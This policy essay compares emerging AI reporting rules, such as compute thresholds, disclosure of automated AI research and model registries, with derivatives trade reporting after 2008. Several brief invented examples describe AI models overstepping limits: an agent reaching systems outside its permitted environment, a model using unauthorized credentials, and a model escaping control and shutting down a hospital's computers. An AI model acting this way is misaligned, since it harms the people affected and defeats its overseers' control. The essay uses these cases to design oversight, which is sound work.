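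Compute used after training matters too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Other leading companies soon copied the approach. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model. The paper suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that heavy use of inference might cut the training compute needed for some abilities from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a much smaller reduction would move some models below the threshold.

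Models used only inside the company can also escape reporting, even when they are far above the threshold. The EU largely exempts them. California covers internal use, but it keeps no register of the developers its law applies to, and each company decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. Charnock and Mehta (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose categories of information that companies could use both in public documents and in the private periodic reports that the new laws require. These categories would improve the reports of companies already covered, but they would not extend reporting to any others.

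### The case for a threshold

Despite these faults, a compute threshold can trigger a report before the model exists, which the alternatives largely cannot do. A developer can do the calculation above while planning the run, months before anyone can test the model. The calculation takes almost no effort and requires little judgment except near the threshold. A company would find it hard to explain how it overlooked a training run ten times over the threshold.

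Small firms are unlikely to cross the American threshold by accident. Epoch cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and estimates that training used 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A university laboratory or young company with a few million dollars to spend would not get near the threshold.

Compute is also a reasonable guide to a model's ability when nothing better is available. Epoch finds that models with more training compute tend to score higher on tests, although individual models can depart far from this trend. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to abandon compute triggers, concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any compute threshold set today. If so, a threshold is more likely to miss capable models somewhat behind the leaders than the leaders themselves.

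In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. The European Commission can already amend its threshold without a new law, for reasons such as better algorithms or hardware. California requires only a yearly reassessment.

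### Companies, capabilities and official decisions

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and found broad agreement on developers' duties, but much less on which models and companies should have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the company. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

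One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and that some dangers don't belong to any single model. A thief might steal an unpublished training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or hundreds of small models might work together on a task that none could do alone. The argument draws a comparison with finance, where a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also recommends targeting developers, because a system's abilities come from the combination of models, surrounding software and compute.

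The table applies the different tests to four invented models.

| Model and developer | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | American threshold, 10²⁶ | Company spends over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on sale in Europe; developer spends $300 million a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, internal research only; developer spends $5 billion | Largely exempt while internal | Covered | Covered |
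| 10²⁴ FLOP, distilled from a larger model; developer spends $5 billion | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Covered |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, designs proteins; developer spends $50 million | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered |

The company test works best for the two models that a rich developer keeps internal or makes small. It misses the first model, which has more training compute than most of those on Epoch's 2025 list. As in the swap market, a group can also escape the test by dividing its spending among affiliates, unless the law adds them together. The sample statute's definition of AI research would also be open to dispute, since it depends partly on whether a company aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

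A spending test is better than a revenue test for finding dangerous research. California's law uses a revenue test, so a developer with billions from investors but no customers would not count as large and would not have to send internal-use summaries. But neither test determines when a report is due. Under the rules for swap dealers, the size of a firm's business determines whether it must register, and each contract it signs triggers a report. AI laws could likewise use a test of the company, like its spending, to decide who reports, and then list the events that require a report, such as the start of a large run or a new internal use.

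A trigger based on measured capability would be closest to what regulators care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition adjusts as the technology advances, but a model could fall outside it because other models had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before. The Center for Data Innovation wants the Commerce Department's testing center to develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

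Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two serious objections. Capabilities are hardest to determine during training, when an early warning would be most useful. And if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. The June 2026 executive order partly avoids the second problem because the government, rather than the developer, runs the test. But developers can't calculate in advance whether the order will cover their models, and the government tests a model only if its developer asks. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a fellow's project that would add independent assessment and publish the criteria for choosing the partners who get early access.

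The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The revoked American order of 2023 would have covered such a model automatically, under its lower limit for biological models. A special threshold like this seems preferable where lawmakers can name the danger in advance. Designation is useful for dangers that nobody foresaw, but officials have to know about the model first.

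Financial regulators have had mixed experience with designation. After 2010, an American council of regulators could designate a large nonbank company for Federal Reserve supervision. It designated AIG in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued and won in 2016, the council released AIG in 2017, and by the end of 2018 no company was still designated. A reporting duty that depended on designation alone could disappear just as quickly.

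### Reports on AI that builds AI

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute thresholds to deteriorate faster if AI takes over much of AI research, because automated researchers might find ways to train strong models with less compute. The company would know about such a change long before any threshold reflected it. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed requiring major developers to tell the federal government whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the White House task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers.

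Two months earlier, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had outlined a system for such reports, in which a developer would file confidentially every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. ARI adapted this schedule from the reports that public companies file with the SEC. The reported figures would include the share of compute used for autonomous research and the share of the AI's outputs that people examine.

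Suppose a developer reports in April that AI agents working on their own use 30 percent of its research compute and that staff check one output in ten. In May the company lets a new model design experiments, and the agents' share rises to 60 percent while staff check one output in fifty. If the rules counted this as a material change, the government would learn of it within days instead of in July. Of all the AI schemes, this one is closest to swap reporting, in which firms send regular updates and a further report when the facts change.

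Two firms that amend a swap have a signed document to prove it, but someone has to decide which changes in a research program are material. ARI would leave the measurement rules to a regulator. Those rules would need to include numbers, or each developer would set its own standard. The share of compute can also mislead, as a notional amount can. A short piece of automated work that used little compute but discovered a much better training method would hardly affect the percentage. ARI sensibly insists on measures that an auditor can check, but the most important development in a quarter might need a paragraph of explanation.

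The blueprint would apply to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that had once crossed the compute threshold would stay covered even if its later models needed less compute, as long as it kept spending at least $100 million a year on training. A newcomer that reached the same capabilities without ever crossing the compute threshold would not have to report. ARI calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle, then move to a capability-based definition once one is workable. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also asks Congress for a law requiring transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research, including incident reporting and whistleblower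 protection.

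## Whether the reports are usable and can be checked

For more than a year after American dealers began reporting their swaps, officials could barely use the data, mainly because nobody had set a common format. The same thing could easily happen with AI. Checking whether a report is true is a separate problem, and for AI it is probably the harder one.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit default swaps traded by its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. A Senate subcommittee found that the office had increased the net notional amount of its credit portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in about three months. Much of the increase was protection that its London traders sold on an index of large American companies. They sold so much that protection on the index became noticeably cheaper than protection on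 the individual companies in it. Hedge funds noticed the gap and traded against it. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, the trader responsible, the London Whale.

The London Whale was an enormous derivatives position held by one bank, JPMorgan, and much of it referred to a single index, so a repository should make such a position easy to find. But in *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, a speech to securities lawyers and compliance officers, O'Malia (2013) reported that the agency's staff "cannot find the London Whale in the current data files." JPMorgan had got rid of most of the position before dealers began regular reporting, so the staff probably meant that they could not have found one like it.

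O'Malia blamed the CFTC's own rules, which set no standard format and so left each of the 70 or more dealers to report in the format of its internal systems. One dealer might enter a notional amount of ten million as 10,000,000 and another as 10, because its staff knew the column was in millions. If 70 dealers each fill in 30 fields in their own way, someone has to work out 2,100 translations before adding anything up. With a common format, each dealer still has to translate its own records, but its staff understand them and the CFTC's staff do not.

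O'Malia complained that the rules also called for more than a thousand fields per swap, many of which arrived empty. The agency was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load the data without crashing.

A year later, O'Malia said staff still struggled to measure the exposures of the most important firms. To look up swaps, they had to visit each repository's website, request a report, and scroll through 200 or more columns. Two economists worked full time on the CFTC's weekly summary of the market.

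By then, part of the trouble was commercial. When a clearing house takes over a swap, it has to tell the repository that holds the original report that the original contract has ended. Miedema (2014), in *Market operators hinder CFTC as it seeks to monitor swaps*, cited several sources who said DTCC was not accepting some of these messages, and one who said the exchange groups CME and ICE were not sending others. All three companies said they were following the rules. As a result, the CFTC had some incomplete records and counted some trades twice.

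CME and ICE each owned a clearing house and a repository, and automatically sent the trades they cleared to their own repositories. DTCC, which had a near monopoly on swaps data before the reforms, was suing the CFTC to stop this practice. The three companies did cooperate on common formats, Miedema was told, perhaps because no company loses customers by adopting a common date format. Regulators can get agreement on formats by inviting the industry to a working group, but they probably need a firm rule where a company would lose business by cooperating.

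### Two reports of one swap

Even when officials can read a report, they need a way to check whether it is correct. TRAction's *Pairing and matching under EMIR Refit* explains that a repository in the EU pairs the two sides' reports of a trade by transaction identifier and party, then checks whether their contents match.

Suppose a bank in Paris sells protection on €10 million of a company's debt to a fund in Luxembourg, and a clerk at the fund picks the wrong option from a menu.

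| Field | Bank's report | Fund's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | Same code | Same code | The reports pair |
| Notional amount | €10,000,000 | €10,000,000 | Agree |
| Seller of protection | Bank | Fund | Disagree |
| End date | June 20, 2031 | June 20, 2031 | Agree |

The reports can be paired as the same trade, but their details don't match because the fund's report has the direction wrong. If officials had only that report, they would think the fund had sold €10 million of protection when it had bought that amount, an error of €20 million in its net position.

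Comparing totals would not reveal this mistake. One test in ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR* (2025) adds up the notional amount that each of two firms reports for its trades with the other, then subtracts one total from the other. Here the difference is zero, although the two firms disagree about which of them must pay if the company defaults.

The dashboard's test for margin looks at both directions:

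difference = |A received − B posted| + |A posted − B received|

If the fund reports that it received €300,000 and the bank reports that it posted €250,000, and neither reports collateral going in the other direction, the difference is €50,000. ESMA divides this by the sum of the reported amounts, €550,000, to get about 9 percent.

A mismatch shows that at least one of the reports is wrong, but not which one. ESMA notes that regulators may therefore have to approach both firms, in two countries if the trade crosses a border. If both reports contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. This is a danger because many firms get identifiers, valuations and margin figures from clearing houses and the large firms that deal directly with clearing houses. ESMA has found that these institutions often report inconsistently. If neither party reports a trade, the repository has nothing to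 compare.

### How good the European data are

When the EU launched its new reporting format in April 2024, repositories rejected 20 percent of records, according to ESMA. *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, gives a figure of nearly 25 percent and reports that some records went missing. By February 2025 the rejection rate was between 1 and 2.5 percent. ESMA's other measures, which cover open contracts, also improved.

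| Share of open contracts with this problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade lacks a report from one side | 34% | 20.5% | 10–12% |
| Combined position lacks a report from one side | 55% | 22% | 10–12% |
| Valuation is out of date | about 25% | 16% | under 5% |
| End date is missing or implausible | about 11% | just over 10% | about 2% |

ESMA found that the share of reports that repositories could not pair also fell, from about 30 percent in mid-2024 to between 10 and 12 percent at the end of 2025. Officials still cannot compare the two sides of the contracts in these unpaired reports.

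Measuring from mid-2024 exaggerates the improvement, because firms were still struggling with the new format then. Before the rewrite, repositories rejected an average of 1.4 percent of records, about the same share as in early 2025. At the end of 2024, 13 percent of open contracts had no valuation, which ESMA describes as similar to the level before the rewrite. That share rose above 25 percent in the spring of 2025 and then fell to about 10 percent.

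The clearest improvement is in outdated valuations. On 2021 data, ESMA found that more than 20 percent of derivatives did not receive the daily valuation update that the law requires. The share counted as outdated is now below 5 percent. The current test is a little more lenient, since it allows a couple of working days, but that can't explain the whole drop. Current valuations matter a good deal in a crisis. If the valuation of a position like the London Whale's were three weeks old, the repository would still show the right notional amount, but an official would not see how much money the bank had lost in those weeks.

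ESMA attributes much of the improvement to the new format, pressure from supervisors and automated checks at the repositories. At the end of 2024 it asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, firms had at least halved the number of faulty records in 149 of these cases. Fines played little part, as the EU's regulators imposed a total of €90,000 for breaches of the reporting rule in 2024.

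ESMA also calculates how many reports fail to match, but this is not among the indicators it includes in its report for 2025. An older official figure appears in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*, a Risk.net article based on a freedom of information request. It sounds dreadful that 60 percent of trades did not match, but a single disagreement is enough to make a trade fail. Suppose two careful firms agree 99 percent of the time on each of 61 unrelated fields. The chance that they agree on all of them is

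0.99⁶¹ ≈ 0.54

so nearly half their trades would fail.

I chose 61 because that is how many fields repositories had to add to the comparison in April 2026.

KDPW, the Polish company that runs one of the repositories, explains in *EMIR Trade Repository development* that four of the new fields concern daily valuations. The matching rate may well fall after this change even if firms report as accurately as before. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, reminded firms in *EMIR Reconciliation Reports* (2025) that they must have arrangements for dealing with failed comparisons.

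### Free text and standard fields

The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to report under its abandoned AI rule, so an official could read every report and telephone every company. AI regulators may not need a standard format, since they don't have to cope with 35 million open contracts as derivatives regulators do.

California's form allows incident reports like these two invented examples. One company writes that an internal coding agent "accessed systems outside its permitted environment" and that staff have revoked its access. Another writes that a model "obtained credentials it was not authorized to use" during an engineering task. Even if both statements are true, an official can't tell from them how long either model had this access, whether either reached anyone else's computers, or whether the second company's model is the one that company reported on in the spring.

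If each report had separate entries for the model, when the incident began, when it was discovered, and which systems it affected, the official could compare one report with another. After a few years, the state could also work out whether companies were noticing such incidents faster, which it can't do from statements that leave out the dates.

The EU has gone further toward a standard. Its Code of Practice includes a form for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The Code also lists what a company should report about a serious incident, including the dates, the model involved and the chain of events. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for AI incident reports in 2025. It has 29 criteria, about as many as the 30 data elements the CFTC started with when it began to standardize reports on credit default swaps.

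Starting with a short list is sensible, given what happened to the CFTC's thousand fields. Charnock and Mehta's categories for internal deployments would determine which subjects a report covers, but somebody also has to define the units, because officials can compare the answers only if every company measures things like the number of users or the share of research done by AI in the same way.

Models also need an identifying code. This could be a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters even one of them. A developer could put the hash in its report, and a government tester could then confirm that it had received the reported model. But any further training changes the hash, so companies would also need a lasting name for the family each version belongs to.

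Standard fields still matter, even though language models can now read a few paragraphs of prose and fill in a table. In 2013 a computer could add up reports only if they had the same format, so a language model would have saved the CFTC's two economists a lot of work. But it can't fill in a date that the company left out, and if it guesses, the official has a new error to find. Reports also need some free text, because the most worrying incident may be one that no field covers.

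### Checking a training run against the chips

A developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider has something like a counterparty. The provider records how many chips the customer rented and for how long so that it can bill for them. It has a financial reason not to undercount, and the customer has a reason to dispute any overcount.

Suppose a provider reports that a developer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 manages with 16-bit numbers. If the developer achieved 40 percent of this peak, the total was

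20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the developer has reported a training run of about this size, the two records agree.

The weak point is the 40 percent figure, which the provider may not know. Without it, the rental record gives only an upper limit of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which assumes the chips ran at their peak for the whole 90 days. A developer that reported 3 × 10²⁶ must have used other chips too. If it reported 5 × 10²⁴, it would be claiming to have used about 3 percent of the capacity it paid for, and an official could reasonably ask about the rest.

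The same record can be enough to tell whether a developer crossed one threshold but not another. The developer would have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it achieved 6.4 percent of the chips' peak, so it almost certainly did if it used them for a single training run. To cross the American threshold of 10²⁶, it would have needed 64 percent, which is unusually high. But an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and 32 percent of that higher peak would be enough. The official would have to ask which kind of arithmetic the developer used.

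None of this shows what the chips were for. They might have trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered customers' questions with an existing model. Heavy, steady traffic between thousands of chips suggests training, but it does not show what the model learned or how dangerous it is. A protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ operations would use less than 2 percent of the compute in this example.

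A developer could also split its work among three providers. If it rented the same number of chips from each for the same period, each provider would see about 6 × 10²⁵ operations out of a total of 1.9 × 10²⁶. The providers would be like the five dealers who each bought protection from the same seller and thought the seller was sound. An authority could add up the three records if all three identified the customer in the same way.

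The method works least well for companies that own their data centers, such as Google, Meta and xAI, because the developer and the operator are the same company. The electricity supplier is still a separate company, so its records could provide an outside check. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, then 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Electricity use on that scale could reveal a large unreported data center, but it is a much cruder measure of a training run than a rental record.

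Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a more ambitious check, in which chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information about its training runs to prove to an inspector how it had produced those weights. The inspector could then check what the chips had been used for as well as how many there were. This would require changes to the chips, a register of their owners, and a right to inspect, and no AI law now in force provides for these.

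### What happened to cloud-provider reporting

The American government has tried to make cloud providers report on foreign customers. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make providers verify the identity of these customers. Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report those who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

The department proposed a rule in January 2024. It would have given a provider 15 days to report such a customer. The report would have included an estimate of the operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the type of chip, which are nearly all the entries needed for the calculation above. But the rule's purpose was to stop foreign hackers from using American computers, and it covered only foreign customers, so it would not have given the government a second report on OpenAI or Anthropic.

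The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not cancel the separate 2021 order on customers' identities.

Biden's order required computing clusters to be reported whether or not the customers were foreign, but only above 10²⁰ operations per second, or 100,000 chips of the kind in the example. This threshold fit poorly with the one for training runs. The 20,000-chip cluster would have been exempt, although at 40 percent of its peak speed it could complete a reportable training run of 10²⁶ operations in 145 days.

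California's legislature passed a broader rule in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record who their customers were and assess whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and its successor, SB 53, puts no such duty on cloud providers.

Providers have a reasonable objection to these rules, because customers don't want providers to look at what they are running, and a provider would have to look to judge whether a model might help with cyberattacks. A rule that required only the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, and the dates would avoid most of this problem. The provider already has these facts, and an official could do the rest of the calculation.

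### Auditors, testers and employees

An outside auditor can examine things a cloud provider can't, such as the developer's code, the permissions of its internal models, and tests that staff ran but left out of a report. This access is the main appeal of Illinois's requirement for an outside evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several levels of assurance, from a limited check over a short period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

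AIG's history gives some reason to take audits seriously. In February 2008, seven months before its rescue, the company disclosed that its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found a material weakness in how AIG valued its super-senior swaps. The auditor had access to the company's books and knew what to look for. But AIG had already been selling the swaps for years, and it had stopped writing most new ones on subprime mortgages in 2006. An annual audit of an AI developer could also come too late, after the developer had replaced the model in question twice.

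Auditors also depend on the companies that pay them, as rating agencies depended on the banks whose CDO slices they gave top grades. A law can reduce the conflict by setting standards for auditors, limiting how long one firm audits the same developer, or letting the regulator choose the auditor. It can't do much about the shortage of people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them and don't already work for a developer.

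A government tester, such as the Commerce Department's center, is less dependent on the developer's money and can measure what a model can do, which is what officials most want to know and can't calculate from data on chips. If a developer reports that its model gives no real help with cyberattacks and the testers use it to break into a simulated network, the report is wrong. But testers may not know that the company is already using a more capable version internally. It would help if the developer had to report the internal model's hash.

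Employees know about the internal version because they use it. They may also know why a report is missing, which no outside record would show. For example, a manager may have decided not to write a risk assessment that the company would then have had to summarize for California.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

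A tip from an employee can start an investigation, but it can't replace a regular second report. A European repository that receives only one side of a swap marks it as unpaired the next day and tells the firm. But if no employee contacts the AI Office about a model, officials can't conclude anything from that.

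## Who holds the reports and who may read them

Officials can compare or add up only the reports they are allowed to read. When the G20 leaders promised in 2009 to have every over-the-counter derivative reported, few expected access to be a problem. Clancy recalls in *Data fragmentation hampers oversight* that reporting looked like the least controversial part of the reforms, and that DTCC's warehouse for credit derivatives was already running. Five years later, firms were sending their reports to repositories all over the world, and few authorities could read the data held in another country.

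### From one warehouse to 25

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators in the large economies. In September 2014 it counted 25 trade repositories in 11 jurisdictions that were open or had announced plans to open (FSB 2014).

Repositories multiplied partly because compulsory reporting created a market worth entering, and CME and ICE opened their own to compete with DTCC's. They also multiplied because each country wrote its own reporting rule, and most wanted a repository that they could inspect and punish themselves.

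Every additional repository makes more work for officials. The FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015) notes that each one could choose its own data format and connection method and require separate accounts and legal documents.

Dividing the reports among countries can also hide a seller's total exposure, which the reports are supposed to reveal. Suppose the seller with $8 billion of capital, who sold $10 billion of protection to each of five dealers, is based on an island with no reporting rule. The dealers are in New York, Paris, Hong Kong, Singapore and Tokyo, and each reports its contract correctly. But each country's regulator sees only one contract, with a likely payout of $6 billion, which the seller can afford. Like the dealers before 2008, none of the regulators can see that the seller's likely payouts total $30 billion.

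Privacy and secrecy laws made some reports useless even to the authority that received them. In August 2014 the OTC Derivatives Regulators Group (2014), which includes the heads of the main derivatives regulators, complained to the FSB about data protection, bank secrecy and state secrecy laws that stopped firms from naming the other party to a trade. One law could require a dealer to report the name while another prohibited it. Some countries allowed the name if the other party consented, but required a new consent each time the dealer updated the report, so a five-year swap with daily valuations could require more than 1,200 consents.

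Several regulators responded by letting firms leave out the counterparty's name, a practice called masking. By 2018 Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the CFTC allowed it for some trades, according to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018). Firms typically masked 5 percent of trades or fewer, and the masked trades tended to be small. This is reassuring for measuring the whole market but less so for examining any one firm, because searching for a seller's name won't find the contracts that omit it. Banks told the FSB that they had trouble getting consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds, some of which are very large investors.

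The FSB set a deadline of June 2018 for removing these barriers. By that September, 22 of its 25 member jurisdictions had complied. Mexico still had a barrier that consent could not overcome, Saudi Arabia required its own authority's approval, and the position in China was unclear.

### The promise to pay

A foreign regulator can read a repository's data directly, by logging in whenever its staff like, or indirectly, by asking the repository's home regulator for particular data and waiting for it. International guidance recommends direct over indirect access because a regulator looking for a hidden risk may not know what to ask for.

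The United States offered authorities direct access to swap data on a condition that almost none of them could meet. The Dodd-Frank Act required an authority to sign a confidentiality agreement and to promise to indemnify the repository and the CFTC, meaning that it would cover their expenses if the shared data led to a lawsuit. The clause protected a repository from paying for someone else's leak. But public bodies often can't legally make an open-ended promise to pay, and the Jim Hamilton blog (2017) recounts that the CFTC was already worried about this when it adopted its rules in 2011. ISDA says foreign authorities were "unable or unwilling" to sign.

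The clause also applied to other American authorities. In November 2015, seven years after Lehman's bankruptcy, the FSB reported that no domestic authority except the repositories' own regulator had access to the data. Canadian firms reported to repositories in the United States, so the Bank of Canada would have had to indemnify an American company and an American agency before it could look directly at trades reported under Canadian rules. It might have been able to get the data through a provincial securities regulator, but nobody had tried.

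The EU also restricted foreign regulators' access to its repositories. A country without a trade repository could get direct access by signing a memorandum of understanding with ESMA, as Australia's authorities did, but a country with one also needed an international agreement with the EU. Some American agencies said such an agreement would count as a treaty, which they had no authority to make. The EU never concluded an agreement of this kind with any country, so for years the two largest reporting systems were closed to each other's regulators.

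Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2012 to repeal the indemnity clause, but Congress didn't repeal it until December 2015, as part of the FAST Act, a law that mainly funded roads. Giancarlo (2015), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on Enactment of the FAST Act*, called the clause "a major flaw" that had kept regulators from sharing swap data internationally. Authorities still have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The CFTC didn't remove the indemnity requirement from its own rules until June 2018, almost eight years after the Dodd-Frank Act. By late 2018, EU lawmakers had also approved ending the treaty requirement.

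The technical work takes far less time than the legal work. One repository told the FSB that it could probably connect a regulator from outside the EU within weeks of the legal agreement. But some repositories that were open to foreign authorities said none had ever applied, so legal barriers alone cannot explain why so little data crossed borders.

### Combining data without a single repository

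During the legal disputes, the FSB considered whether to build a system to combine the data from every repository. Its *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) compares three designs.

| Design | Where the data stay | Who removes duplicates | Who hides names if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | Copied regularly to the center | The central body | The central body |
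| Central index | In the repositories, and retrieved when someone asks | The central body | The central body |
| No center | In the repositories | Each authority that collects the data | The repositories or their home regulators |

The last column matters, for example, when a central bank is allowed to see how risk is distributed but not the firms' names. A central body can call the overextended seller "Firm 17" in all five reports, so the central bank will notice that Firm 17 has sold $50 billion of protection. If five repositories each invent a name for the seller, it will look like five unrelated firms.

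In its final report, the FSB found the first two designs "highly preferable" to the third, which was the only one available. It wanted global codes, changes to national laws and an estimate of the costs before anyone started building. The codes alone took about another decade. Some firms doubted the whole idea. According to The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation*, the FOA, an industry group, thought the FSB should first define what the combined data was for. That was a fair request, because estimating the size of the market requires much less data than finding one dangerous seller, though finding such a seller was a large part of the reason for having repositories.

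Nobody has built a single global trade repository. *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all?*, a WatersTechnology column, gives "Not a hope in hell!" as the consensus of eight people in the industry who were asked whether there could ever be one.

### Two agencies in one country

The data are divided even within the United States, because the CFTC regulates index CDS and the SEC regulates single-company CDS.

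Suppose a fund sells $10 billion of protection on an index and buys the same amount on the individual companies in it. The CFTC's data show a $10 billion bet that the companies will survive, and the SEC's data show an equal bet that they won't. Only someone with both sets of data can tell that the fund has little at stake. If the fund instead sells protection in both markets, each agency sees only half of its position. The example is realistic, because hedge funds traded on the gap between these two markets when they bet against the London Whale.

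On March 11, 2026, the SEC and the CFTC signed a memorandum of understanding that replaced one from 2018 and covers rulemaking, examinations, enforcement and data. According to Hogan Lovells' *SEC and CFTC sign updated MOU*, the agencies "will work to enable" direct access to each other's repositories. This access would be subject to confidentiality and security standards, and the agencies also plan to coordinate their purchases of data and analytical tools (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

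The agreement is welcome, but Arnold & Porter's *Singing the Same Tune* (2026) points out that it isn't legally binding. It also came more than four years after firms began reporting to the SEC, even though the two agencies belong to one government and had no treaty to negotiate or foreign privacy law to deal with. A-Team Insight's *Swap Data Was Supposed to Deliver Transparency* cautions that the agreement leaves the divided reporting system in place, and that the agencies must still learn to make sense of the data they collect.

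### Where reports on AI go

AI reporting is starting out similarly divided. Suppose in February 2027 a model made by a large Californian developer escapes its operator's control and shuts down the computers of a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies. The developer may have to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the EU's AI Office and the White House task force. California's form has no field for the model's name, so an official in New York who received a copy might not be sure it described the same incident.

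Other bodies hold different information about the same models, and no one office has a right to all of it. The Commerce Department's testing center has its own measurements, and the National Security Agency may have the results of a classified test, which state officials generally can't read without a security clearance. Under Illinois's law, outside evaluators will also have records.

California may share incident reports with the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the text in Counsel Stack doesn't mention foreign governments, so the AI Office in Brussels has no clear way to obtain a Californian report. It is at least doubtful whether a New York agency counts as an appropriate state agency.

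The section on sharing also leaves out large developers' summaries of the risks of internal use, so it gives California no way to pass them to the federal government. These summaries are the only regular reports on internal models that any American law requires. The omission may be deliberate, because California also limits which of its own staff may read the summaries. But if a summary described a model that could break into military networks, the officials who read it would want to tell someone in the federal government, and they would have to look elsewhere in the law for permission.

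Swap law requires a written confidentiality agreement before a repository shares data. The California section only directs officials to weigh the risks first and doesn't require the recipient to sign anything. This makes sharing quicker in an emergency but gives the developer less protection. The exemption from public disclosure also applies only to California's public records law, so a copy in a federal agency's files would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exceptions for trade secrets and national security.

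### Proposals for a national registry

Before most of these laws existed, *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) proposed a single national registry. Developers of models at about the level of GPT-4 or above would give the government a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the weights or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry.

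To enforce registration, the proposal would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or to use one as a customer. It assumes that most developers would comply, so the few who avoided registering would stand out and could be investigated.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Hadfield, develops the idea in much more detail. A developer would register a model before its public release and check the entry twice a year. To save work, it could keep full entries for only the most capable models in each family. Developers would not need a license. The registry would be confidential, except that anyone could look up whether a particular model was registered.

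McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself, with as little outsourcing as possible. They cite the rating agencies before 2008 and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as examples of what can go wrong when an authority relies on outsiders. They also think officials will learn about AI by running a registry. Derivatives regulators instead left the databases to private companies, one of which sued the CFTC over where the reports should go.

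Both proposals have a gap for models that developers use only internally, which is where AI reporting most needs help. Enforcement through customers doesn't work for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the model has no customers. McKernon and colleagues tie registration to public deployment, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year without registering it. Their registry also might not collect incident reports. It would complement California's system more than replace it.

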